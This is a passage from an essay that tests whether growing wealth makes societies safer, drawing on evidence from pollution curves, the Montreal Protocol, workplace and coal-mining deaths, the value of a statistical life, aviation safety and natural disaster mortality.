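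A result that Stern takes from the theoretical literature shows how much substitutes matter. Let σ measure how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs, such as filters or cleaner fuel. In a simple model where polluters pay the full cost of the harm they do, pollution rises with the size of the economy if

1/σ > γ

and falls if 1/σ is smaller than γ, the curvature of utility. With γ at 1.5, pollution falls once σ is above about 0.67. A fall in pollution can therefore come from people valuing extra consumption less, or from an engineer inventing a better filter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need γ to be above 1, and the history of sulphur and lead can't confirm that it is, because cheap filters and fuels would explain the same history.

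The timing also counts against a sudden shift toward cleaning up at some level of wealth. *The Green Solow Model*, by the economists William Brock and Scott Taylor, includes American data in which sulphur dioxide per dollar of output started falling about 25 years before total emissions peaked. For nitrogen oxides the gap was about 50 years. American industry was already getting cleaner while total emissions were rising, unlike the society in Stokey's model, which starts cleaning up only once it is rich enough. Total emissions began to fall when emissions per dollar were falling faster than output was growing.

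Still, this half of the record mostly supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Societies that could afford to cut harms to their own citizens did so through strict regulation, and kept growing. Their model assumes that a society that puts all its gains into safety ends up safer, which was true at least for these pollutants.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on ozone-depleting gases, even though these gases seem like the kind of harm that governments would neglect. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released. They destroy ozone for decades, letting in more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chemists identified the danger in 1974, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and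 governments signed the treaty in 1987.

The most important reason is that the benefits far exceeded the cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times what it cost them. Even if no other country had taken part, cutting CFCs would have been worth dozens of times the cost.

In the example of 20 equal countries, each counts only its own twentieth of the benefit, so it acts alone only if the total benefit is more than 20 times the cost. Cutting CFCs easily met this condition, but most cuts in carbon dioxide don't. The same agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers 5% of the damage loses $9.50, so if it considers only its own interests, it should pay at most $9.50 to avoid emitting a tonne.

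Actual policies have been close to this. Among countries that price carbon at all, Bettarelli and colleagues count a carbon tax as strict if it averages at least $6 a tonne across the whole economy and all years since 1989. Current prices are often higher than these long averages, and governments also use subsidies and bans. But a strict policy by the standards of the past three decades has charged polluters about a thirtieth of the estimated damage. Even policies this weak seem to help. At average income, an extra 1% of income goes with 1.41% more emissions per person, but only 1.07% more where policy is stricter by one standard deviation.

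The Protocol also dealt with countries that might prefer to let others pay. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost access to the market. Poorer countries got extra time, as well as money from a fund that richer ones paid into. Only a few large companies made CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, while substitutes were in development. Nobody had to change how they lived, since a refrigerator works equally well with a different gas.

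Violations could also be detected. In 2018 scientists noticed that the banned gas CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and they traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell back within about two years. Secret work on a pathogen can't be detected this way, because it leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

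The Protocol therefore shows that countries with separate interests can control a global harm, so Shulman's objection doesn't always hold. But they did so when each major country stood to gain overwhelmingly, substitutes were cheap, producers were few and detection was reliable, and wealth doesn't create these conditions by itself. For a danger that lacks them, carbon dioxide is the better comparison, and it supports Shulman's objection. Since governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, income per person has grown in most of the world, and emissions have grown too.

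Cheaper substitutes for fossil fuels may now be curbing carbon emissions, which concern for others failed to do. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand, according to Global Carbon Budget. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, equal to more than a quarter of the world's fossil fuel emissions. Emissions still rose by 0.7% that year. If they start to fall permanently, better technology will be as much the cause as greater wealth.

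### Harms that build up

A late fall in pollution does more damage when the harm accumulates. Warming depends roughly on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, much as the chance of survival depends on cumulative risk. Even if emissions peaked tomorrow, the planet would keep warming until they were close to zero. Deng and colleagues expect that by 2029 the world will have used up the emissions that would leave an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Although nearly everything went right in the effort to protect the ozone layer, it should not return to its 1980 condition until around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

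The economist Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues made a related objection in 1995, when the World Bank and others were presenting growth as the cure for pollution. Getting rich first and cleaning up later works only if the early damage doesn't stop growth and people can reverse enough of it. London survived its smogs and then passed laws against them. An existential catastrophe on the rising side of the curve would leave nobody to reach the falling side, so it matters how high the risk gets as well as whether it eventually falls.

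Stern describes how the main air pollutants also changed, from smoke and dust to sulphur and nitrogen oxides, and then to carbon dioxide. Each problem was harder to confine to one place than the last, and solving one could worsen another. Tall chimneys cleared the air around power stations by sending sulphur to neighbouring countries, and the first substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to phase down only in 2016. Each pollutant can follow its own Kuznets curve while the total danger keeps rising. This pattern is closer to Thorstad's expectation that new technology will keep bringing new dangers than to a single rise and fall in risk.

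## Why deaths at work have fallen

Factory workers who face danger can ask for higher pay, demand a guard on the machine, or leave, options that neighbours breathing the factory's smoke don't have. If wealth makes people safer anywhere, it should therefore do so at work. Economists can also use wages to estimate how much money people want in return for extra danger, and so check whether demand for safety grows faster than income.

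### A century of fatal accidents

Between July 1906 and June 1907, accidents at work killed 195 steelworkers in the county around Pittsburgh. In 1997 they killed 17 steelworkers in the whole United States, according to *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, a review by the CDC, the American public health agency. There were fewer steelworkers by then, but the death rate for all American workers also fell steeply.

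| Country and year | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1913 | about 23,000 | 61 |
| United States, 1933 | 14,500 | 37 |
| United States, 1997 | 5,100 | 4 |
| United States, 2024 | 5,070 | 3.3 |
| Great Britain, 1981 | 495 | about 2 |
| Great Britain, 2005/06 | 217 | about 0.8 |
| Great Britain, 2025/26 | 126 | 0.37 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives the latest American figures, and *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the national safety regulator, HSE, gives the British ones. The American rows don't all count the same deaths. The 2024 total includes homicides and suicides, while the National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends* excludes them and gives a rate of 2.9. The 1933 and 1997 figures also come from the council, so on its measure the risk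 to each worker has fallen by about 92% since 1933. The number of deaths has fallen by only 70%, because the workforce has quadrupled.

Britain's count of deaths among all workers starts in 1981, because before then employers reported only the deaths of employees. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, by the historian Mark Aldrich, gives older figures for some trades. Accidents killed 89 of every 100,000 British railway workers in 1901, and 128 of every 100,000 British coal miners each year between 1900 and 1904. The most dangerous group of British industries today is agriculture, forestry and fishing, where HSE (2026) puts the rate at about 8 per 100,000.

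Progress has slowed in both countries. The American rate was 3.4 in 2015 and 3.3 in 2024, with a peak of 3.7 in between, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). Part of the slowdown has little to do with how dangerous the jobs are. Drug and alcohol overdoses caused 410 of the American deaths in 2024. An ageing workforce also pushes the rate up, because older workers are much more likely to die in accidents. In Britain, those aged 65 and over do so at four times the average rate.

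The gap between the two countries weakens the argument that wealth makes work safer. Americans have considerably higher incomes than Britons but die at work about nine times as often. Much of the gap comes from how each country counts deaths, since the British figures exclude most road accidents. But even without transport accidents, violence and overdoses, the American rate would be about 1.3, more than three times the British rate.

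### Coal mining

Aldrich reports that in 1900–04 American soft-coal mines killed 353 of every 100,000 workers a year, nearly three times the British rate. The American rate had risen by 40% in a decade, while the British rate had fallen. American wages were high and coal was plentiful near the surface, so companies chose methods that saved labour. Miners worked in separate rooms, held up the roof with pillars of coal and relied heavily on blasting. American miners each produced more coal than European miners but died at a higher rate.

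*Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the US mine safety regulator (MSHA), lists the number of miners and deaths for every year. The rates below are calculated from these figures.

| Year | American coal miners | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 448,581 | 1,489 | 332 |
| 1907 | 680,492 | 3,242 | 476 |
| 1930 | 644,006 | 2,063 | 320 |
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 133 |
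| 1968 | 134,467 | 311 | 231 |
| 1975 | 224,412 | 155 | 69 |
| 2000 | 108,098 | 38 | 35 |
| 2025 | 62,246 | 8 | 13 |

Mining deaths fell about 400-fold between 1907 and 2025 because the number of miners fell 11-fold and each miner became 37 times less likely to die in a given year. At the 1907 death rate, about 300 of today's miners would still die each year, rather than eight.

Better technology nearly eliminated explosions, which killed an average of 477 miners a year in 1906–10 and fewer than three a year in 1991–95. Engineers developed explosives and electrical equipment that don't ignite methane, installed better fans, and spread crushed rock over the coal dust so that it couldn't burn. New roof supports reduced deaths from collapses. Machines also introduced new dangers, but these killed far fewer people than the older ones had.

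Between 1950 and 1968, the number of mining deaths halved but the death rate per miner rose, even though average American incomes grew by about half. The rise is partly misleading, because an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men in 1968 and miners may have been working more days a year than in 1950. But Aldrich's figures also show little progress in injuries per hour worked, which fell by a fifth in the 1950s and hardly at all in the 1960s.

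After the Farmington mine disaster, Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, which set compulsory standards for all coal mines and gave federal inspectors much stronger powers. The average death rate in 1971–75 was half what it had been in 1966–70. Income growth can't account for such a sudden change, though a richer public may have been more willing to demand the law. The CDC counts legislation as one important cause among several.

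### What made other jobs safer

In 1900 a worker's death cost an American employer very little. Surveys from the time found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had known of the danger or a colleague had caused the accident. In 1908 a federal law raised the typical cost of a death to a railroad from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed laws that made employers pay fixed compensation for injuries, whoever was at fault.

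According to Aldrich, the long decline in accidents began with these laws. Large companies set up safety departments, put guards on machines and made workers wear hard hats. In steelmaking, deaths per hour worked fell by two thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39. Small companies improved much less, because they paid about the same insurance premium however many accidents they had. They were in the same growing economy, so the difference suggests that liability reduced accidents more than rising incomes alone did.

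Some safety measures also paid for themselves. With automatic couplers and better brakes, railway workers no longer had to step between moving wagons to join them or ride on the roofs to brake them. Both devices raised productivity, and railroads had begun to install them before Congress made them compulsory in 1893. The annual risk of dying while coupling wagons fell by more than half between 1889 and 1901.

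Deaths may also have fallen because people moved from mines and farms to shops and offices. But Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (2003) that 82% to 100% of the fall in US deaths per hour worked happened within industries, mostly construction and manufacturing. This probably understates the effect of people changing jobs, because their data leave out farming, a dangerous industry that millions of Americans left in those years. A factory that hires more clerks also has a lower death rate even if its shop floor is no safer.

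The United States also did not achieve most of this fall by sending dangerous work abroad. About 90% of the fall came before 1960, when imported goods were worth only around 3% of the American economy. Imports could explain more of the later fall. Dangerous jobs can also pass to immigrants without leaving the country. In 2024, Hispanic workers in the United States had a death rate of 4.3 per 100,000, and 68.5% of the Hispanic workers who died were born abroad.

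The effects of unions and inspectors are harder to measure. Railway unions campaigned for safety laws before the First World War, and Aldrich thinks unions became more important after the Second. But they were strongest in the 1940s and 1950s, when compensation payments, equipment and state regulation were also improving. Research on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the national inspectorate that Congress created in 1970, is mixed. Costa and Kahn cite one study that found its inspections improved firms' compliance with the rules, and another that found an effect only for cotton dust.

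Enforcement can also weaken in a rich country. OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections in six months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to figures from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited in Mehta (2026).

### The world as a whole

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that 2.93 million people died from work-related causes in 2019, over 12% more than in 2000. The labour force grew by 26% over the same period, according to the ILO's *A call for safer and healthier working environments* (2023), so the death rate fell by about a tenth, from roughly 95 to 85 per 100,000 workers. This is a much smaller fall than that in fatal accidents in Britain.

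Accidents caused only 330,000 of these deaths, and their number seems to be falling. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* (Takala, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2024) gives a closely related estimate of 312,000 fatal injuries in 2019, down from 380,500 in 2015. High-income countries had about 16,000 of them and Africa about 64,000, although Africa has fewer workers. Many poor countries publish no reliable figures, so the researchers fill the gaps with rates from similar countries nearby.

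Early growth can make work more dangerous, as it did in American mines. In 2005 the ILO reported that fatal accidents seemed to be increasing in some fast-growing Asian countries, according to ISHN's *Work-related death toll reaches 2.2 million worldwide*.

Disease causes nearly nine tenths of work-related deaths, and even rich countries have a poor record on it. Accidents killed 126 British workers last year, but HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work kills around 13,000 people a year through cancer and lung disease. Asbestos takes decades to kill, so many of those now dying breathed it in before the 1980s. Few workers knew what asbestos would do to them, so they were less able to object to it than to an unguarded machine, which they could see.

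Estimates of disease also depend on which causes researchers include. UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early* (2026) reports a new ILO estimate of more than 840,000 deaths a year from conditions linked to long hours, insecurity and bullying. Counting more causes can raise the total even if no job has become more dangerous.

### How wages put a price on danger

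Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 a year more. Ten thousand people in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total extra pay for many small risks that add up to one expected death, not a sum for which anyone has agreed to die.

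Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare thousands of workers and adjust for differences such as schooling, age and location. In one of Costa and Kahn's calculations for 1980, an extra death per million hours of work went with an extra $5.66 an hour in pay. Over a million hours, workers would therefore earn an extra $5.66 million for one extra expected death. When Costa and Kahn also adjusted for non-fatal injuries, the figure fell to about $4.2 million, because some of the extra pay compensated workers for the risk of those injuries.

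Costa and Kahn found that the value of a statistical life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. By these figures, a machine guard that cost $3 million for each life it saved would have been worth buying in 1980 but not in 1940. Jobs also became safer over this period. If safety had improved only because it became cheaper to provide, its price should have fallen. Safety and its price both rose, as one would expect if workers wanted more safety.

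The method works only when workers know the danger and have other jobs to choose from. It also misses people outside the workplace, who have no wage to bargain over. In 2025/26 work-related accidents in Britain killed 104 members of the public. That number has returned to its pre-pandemic level, while deaths among workers were lower than in any other year outside the pandemic.

### Does demand for safety grow faster than income?

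The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. If it is above 1, people will pay a growing share of their income for the same reduction in risk as they get richer, so safety is a luxury in the sense that the argument from wealth depends on. If it is between 0 and 1, richer people will still pay more for the same reduction, but a smaller share of their income.

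| Evidence | Income elasticity | If income doubles, the value of a statistical life rises |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn, American men, 1940–1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.8 to 3.2 times |
| Taiwan, 1982–1997, simple comparison over time | 2 to 5 | 4 to 32 times |
| Taiwan, allowing for workers' choice of job | 0.65 to 0.91 | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| Most reviews that pool wage studies | 0.5 to 1 | 1.4 to 2 times |

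The value of a statistical life in Taiwan rose fivefold in 15 years, while household earnings rose by 60% (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, 2022). Hammitt and colleagues think a simple comparison of the two is misleading, because workers choose how much risk to take and those who mind danger least end up in the riskiest jobs. When they predicted how risky a job each worker would take and what the market paid for that risk, then compared the result with the worker's household income, the income elasticity dropped below 1. They think Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same problem, and it also uses only five years of data, one from each decade.

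But the lower estimate leaves most of the rise in Taiwan's value of a statistical life unexplained. With an elasticity of 0.91, a 60% rise in earnings should raise that value by about 53%, but it rose by 400%. Hammitt and colleagues suggest that the workforce was aging and that new electronics firms offered better careers, so older and more dangerous industries had to pay more to keep their workers. If so, the value of a statistical life rose along with income but largely for other reasons, which might not apply when income next doubles.

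Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation implies an elasticity of about 1.75 at today's incomes, falling toward 1.5 as people get richer. Costa and Kahn's result fits this well, but the lower estimates don't. In standard theory the elasticity should exceed the curvature of utility, γ, so an elasticity of 0.65 to 0.91 would put γ below the threshold of 1 that long-run survival requires. The theory isn't decisive, because this relationship may not hold when people can choose their working hours. Studies of financial risk-taking also usually put γ at 1 or more.

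People pay more for safety as they get richer, but nobody has shown that they pay a rising share of their income. In one of the reviews that Hammitt and colleagues cite, the income elasticity is about 1 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. If it keeps falling as income grows, it would be hard to explain why the planner is willing to give up nearly everything for safety.

### Why flying became safe

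Commercial aviation is the clearest case of a technology whose risk per use fell for decades, even though passengers can't inspect the engines or bargain with the pilot. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years.

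The risk per flight fell by 97%, but the expected number of deaths per year fell by only about 70% because passenger numbers grew. Airlines carried roughly 400 million passengers a year in the early 1970s, which means about 1,100 deaths a year at the older rate. At the newer rate, the 4.5 billion passengers of 2019 would mean about 330.

Early airliners crashed often enough for engineers to learn which faults mattered. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights, until the metal cracked. They published what they learned about metal fatigue, which let rival manufacturers design aircraft to avoid it.

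International rules have since made this kind of investigation routine, with the stated purpose of preventing accidents rather than assigning blame. Flight recorders preserve evidence that a crash might otherwise destroy. Investigators share their findings across borders, so an airline in one country can fix a fault that killed people in another. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to report mistakes confidentially, usually without a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. This lets the industry learn from near misses, which are far more common than crashes.

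Airlines also have strong reasons to act on the findings. Under the main international treaty, an airline owes up to about $200,000 in compensation for a passenger's death even if it did nothing wrong, and can owe more unless it proves it wasn't negligent. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens away customers. Pilots share the danger with their passengers and can refuse to take off.

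Even this system works only when an accident leaves other people alive to study it, and one accident isn't always enough to prevent the next. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor readings led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months later, the same software brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft only after this second crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

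## Why fewer people die in natural disasters

Flying became safer largely because engineers changed the aircraft, but people can't change cyclones or earthquakes, so they have to protect themselves by changing the conditions around them. Deaths from natural disasters are therefore evidence of whether a more capable society can reduce its losses when the danger doesn't shrink. Shulman's case for a safe future partly depends on that ability, since several of his reasons concern withstanding disasters rather than preventing them.

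### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers divide disaster risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is how often a natural event, such as a flood or heatwave, happens and how strong it is. Exposure is how many people and how much property it reaches, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them. A storm that reaches a million people and kills one in every 1,000 causes 1,000 deaths. If twice as many people live in its path but it kills only one in every 10,000, deaths fall to 200.

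Pielke's *Global Disasters* puts the average death toll from natural disasters a century ago at more than 550,000 a year. The reinsurance company Munich Re counted about 8,200 deaths in 2020. Deaths fell because people became less vulnerable. Farms recover faster from bad weather, forecasts are better, buildings are stronger, and famines have become rare in well-functioning democracies. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024) explains that hazards didn't weaken over that period, and climate change has probably made heatwaves and heavy rain worse. Exposure didn't fall either, because the world has four times as many people and many have moved to coastal cities.

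Evacuation temporarily reduces exposure by taking people out of a storm's path for a day or two. But most studies count everyone who lives in the area as exposed, so a successful evacuation looks like lower vulnerability.

*Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll* (Chavez-Demoulin, Jondeau and Mhalla, 2021) counts floods, storms, landslides, wildfires, heatwaves and cold waves in EM-DAT, the largest public disaster database. It scales each death toll to the country's 2019 population so that population growth doesn't hide any progress. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

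| Period | Recorded disasters | Deaths per year | Deaths per disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1979 | 1,171 | 77,062 | about 1,320 |
| 1980–1999 | 3,656 | 33,006 | about 180 |
| 2000–2019 | 6,641 | 26,779 | about 80 |

Deaths per disaster fell 16-fold, but this exaggerates the progress. Officials now record many small floods that nobody would have reported in 1960, which lowers the average even if nobody is safer. Deaths per year are a better guide because small events add few deaths. Annual deaths fell by about two thirds, mostly before 2000.

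The later fall was so small in large part because heatwave deaths rose from 147 a year in the first period to 7,870 in the last. Excluding heatwaves, yearly deaths fell from about 77,000 to 19,000. But two heatwaves, in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010, caused about four fifths of the heat deaths in the last period.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

In November 1970 a cyclone pushed the sea over the low coast of what is now Bangladesh and killed more than 300,000 people. In May 2020 Cyclone Amphan killed 26 people there.

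| Cyclone | Strength (1 to 5) | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 3 | more than 300,000 |
| Urir Char, 1985 | not given | 11,000 to 15,000 |
| Gorky, 1991 | 4 or 5 | about 138,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | 4 | about 3,500 |
| Amphan, 2020 | weakened before landfall | 26 |

Alam (2026), in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*, describes what Bangladesh built over this period. The government had already put up 132 two-storey buildings with shelter space upstairs after cyclones in 1960 and 1961. After 1970 it added shelters with the first floor about 3.7 metres above the ground, so that a storm surge could pass underneath. Construction sometimes stopped, then resumed after the next severe cyclone. Engineers also raised earth mounds that could each hold about 350 livestock, but people seldom used the ones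 far from their villages.

In 1972 Bangladesh's government and the Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which brings warnings, first aid and rescue to coastal communities, according to *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*. The weather service tracks storms by radar and satellite. Warnings go out by loudspeaker, siren and mosque announcement, and since 2009 people have also been able to hear them by phone.

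Warnings alone weren't enough to get everyone to safety. Forecasters identified the 1985 cyclone in time, but many people lived far from a shelter or didn't believe the storm would be severe, and poor families stayed behind to protect their animals. In 1991 the warnings reached people again, but many distrusted them, feared thieves would rob their empty homes, or had no shelter to go to.

The comparison between 1970 and 2020 somewhat overstates Bangladesh's progress. Amphan was stronger than the 1970 storm when far out at sea, but it weakened before coming ashore in India, near the border. Gorky and Sidr are a fairer comparison, since both were very powerful when they struck Bangladesh. Sidr killed about one-fortieth as many people as Gorky had 16 years earlier. Some of that drop was luck, because Sidr hit a stretch of coast partly shielded by mangrove forest.

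The World Bank still classed Bangladesh as a low-income country in 2007. But Bangladesh could use satellites and forecasting methods that richer countries had developed, and concrete shelters are cheap compared with rebuilding every house on the coast. Its ability to protect people from disasters therefore grew faster than its wealth, and this saved people who would have had to wait decades for sturdy homes.

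The shelters only help if people use them. Alam's team interviewed 362 heads of household over 59 who lived within three kilometres of the sea, and found that many were still reluctant to evacuate, preferring to stay at home or go to a stronger house nearby. Younger people may behave differently, but a storm as strong as Sidr could kill many more people than Amphan did.

### Measuring vulnerability directly

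*Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) tested whether people worldwide had become better protected. It used Munich Re's records of 16,412 floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells between 1980 and 2016, which killed about 815,000 people. The yearly number of deaths showed no clear trend, so any fall in vulnerability would be visible only in deaths as a share of the people exposed.

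The records give the centre of each disaster but not the area it affected. Formetta and Feyen drew circles around each centre, with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 kilometres, and used maps of population and economic output to estimate how many people and how much output lay inside each circle. For coastal floods and most river floods, they counted only people and output on land that a once-in-a-century flood would cover.

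The mortality rate is deaths divided by the number of people exposed, and the loss rate is damage divided by the output exposed. For each type of hazard, the study took the median of each rate in each year, separately for richer and poorer countries. It then added the medians across hazards and averaged the totals over ten years to smooth out the jumps.

Between 1980–89 and 2007–16, the mortality rate fell about 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly fivefold. Both fell at every radius used. Poorer countries improved faster, but their mortality rate in 2007–16 was still 4.4 times that of richer countries, and nine times for storms and coastal floods. The improvement slowed over time. Extra income was also associated with a smaller drop in vulnerability in richer countries than in poorer ones.

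Formetta and Feyen used medians, so their result describes a typical disaster and would hardly change if a single storm killed 100,000 people. Their rates also don't adjust for how strong each storm or flood was. If officials recorded more mild events in later years, the median would fall even if protection hadn't improved. The number of recorded events did rise by about 17 a year. Total deaths in Munich Re's records closely match those in EM-DAT, but both databases could have missed the same small events in the 1980s.

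### Has the fall continued?

A 2025 study by the geophysicist B. B. Cael avoids much of this problem by including only disasters that killed at least 30 people, which are harder to overlook. It covers nearly 2,000 floods, storms and temperature extremes since 1988. In Asia, floods and storms that met this threshold became both rarer and less deadly. Better protection can make them rarer even if the weather stays the same, because it keeps some death tolls below 30. Cael estimates that lower vulnerability in Asia saved about 350,000 lives (range 220,000 to 560,000).

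The University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths* attributes much of Asia's improvement to development and early warnings. In Africa, however, deadly floods and storms became more frequent, mainly because more people now live where floods occur. In Europe, deaths from extreme temperatures rose as heatwaves became more common.

Worldwide totals can mislead because a single disaster can dominate a decade. The Pen PK's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up*, a report from the news agency AFP, gives 36,652 storm deaths for 2015–2025, 80% fewer than the 184,237 in the decade before. Most of that fall is due to Cyclone Nargis, which killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. Without it, the fall is only about 20%. Flood deaths fell by 16%, from 66,043 to 55,423.

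Including earthquakes can turn the decline in deaths into a rise. Social Science in Action's *Report on human cost of natural disasters* gives an average of more than 99,700 deaths a year for 2004–2013, higher than before. The 2004 Asian tsunami, Cyclone Nargis and the 2010 Haiti earthquake account for much of this, but the trend was upward even without them.

The latest yearly figures show the same difference between earthquakes and weather. Munich Re counted 17,200 deaths in 2025, up from 11,000 in 2024, mostly because of earthquakes in Myanmar and Afghanistan. Weather disasters killed only about 2,200 people in the first half of 2025, the lowest January-to-June total on record according to Vox. Forecasters can predict a cyclone days ahead, which gives even people in flimsy houses time to leave, but nobody can predict an earthquake in time to evacuate a city, so survival depends on how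 sturdy the buildings are.

Yearly totals also miss many heat deaths, because death certificates usually list heart failure or another illness as the cause. Researchers instead estimate how many more people died than would have died in normal weather. Carbon Brief's *Risk of heat-related deaths has ‘increased rapidly’ over past 20 years* reports an estimate of more than 61,000 heat deaths in Europe in the summer of 2022. That is nearly twice the 32,600 deaths that the reinsurer Swiss Re counted for all natural disasters worldwide that year.

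### Wealth or good government?

A 2005 paper by the economist Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones, but fewer deaths. India's 14 major earthquakes during those years killed 32,117 people, while 18 in the United States killed 143. According to the Australian news site Crikey, Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income rose from $2,000 to $14,000 per person.

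Kahn also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions. Rich countries tend to have both, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or good government reduced deaths. Some of the difference between countries is luck. In 2010 an earthquake killed as many as 300,000 people in Haiti, while a far stronger one killed about 550 in Chile. Chile is richer and enforces strict building codes, but the Haitian earthquake also struck much closer to a capital city.

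Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025), in *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*, tried to separate the effects of economic development from those of peace and good institutions, using data on more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018. They built a model to predict deaths from the severity of each flood, the number of people exposed, and political and economic conditions, then tested it on floods that weren't used to build it. Peace and accountable institutions reduced risk at least as much as economic development did. The model predicts that average flood mortality would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand on democracy, peace and quality of institutions.

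Predicting deaths well doesn't prove what caused them, and war makes countries poorer as well as worse governed. But Libya is a useful case because its oil makes it more than twice as rich per person as Bangladesh. When Storm Daniel struck in 2023, two dams failed above the city of Derna and more than 10,000 people died. Years of civil conflict had left the dams in poor repair. Daniel was also an extreme storm, and Cael estimates that an African storm or flood that deadly should occur about once in two centuries.

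*Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality* examines more than 1,000 cyclones between 1979 and 2016. After adjusting for how many people each cyclone exposed to strong wind and rain, it finds that countries with more effective governments had fewer deaths. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) criticises researchers for using income as a stand-in for the ability to cope with disasters, since this leads to the advice that countries should get richer before the next one. A government also has to be able to raise taxes and spend the revenue on protection such as dikes and shelters.

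For the time of perils, this means wealth can rise for decades without making people much safer if governments are weak or at war. It also means a poor country can become much safer before it is rich.

### When growth and protection add to the danger

Getting richer can make disasters worse at first. The economists Derek Kellenberg and Mushfiq Mobarak, in *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?* (2008), found that risk from landslides rises until income reaches about $3,400 per person, then falls. Risk peaks at about $4,700 for windstorms and $5,000 for floods. They found no such pattern for earthquakes or extreme temperatures.

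One proposed explanation is that people choose where to live. A family may move to a port or river city for better wages, and accept the risk of floods long before it or the city can pay for good defences. Exposure to earthquakes and heatwaves depends less on such choices. The result resembles a Kuznets curve, with risk rising and then falling as incomes grow. It differs from the pollution curve because people move toward an existing danger rather than creating it through their own production.

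Flood defences can have a similar effect, known as the levee effect. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses and a flood destroys them all once every ten years, an average loss of 100 houses a year. The town then builds a levee that lets through only one flood every hundred years. The land now seems safe, so people build there until the town has 20,000 houses. A single flood now destroys all 20,000 once every hundred years, an average loss of 200 houses a year.

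The World Bank economist Stéphane Hallegatte modelled this process in *An exploration of the link between development, economic growth, and natural risk* and applied the model to hurricane floods in New Orleans. Protection improves as people get richer, so floods become less likely, but the property at risk grows faster than the economy. Average losses grow faster than income in poor countries and more slowly than income in rich ones. Hallegatte expects "fewer but more costly disasters". Living behind a levee may still be worthwhile, because a riverside city also earns more. However, a long period without floods can make people feel safer than they are.

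### Lives and property

Warnings can give people time to leave before a flood, but their houses may still be damaged, which is one reason financial losses have not followed the same trend as deaths. In Formetta and Feyen's data, annual damage rose by about $2.6 billion per year after adjusting for inflation, while deaths showed no clear trend.

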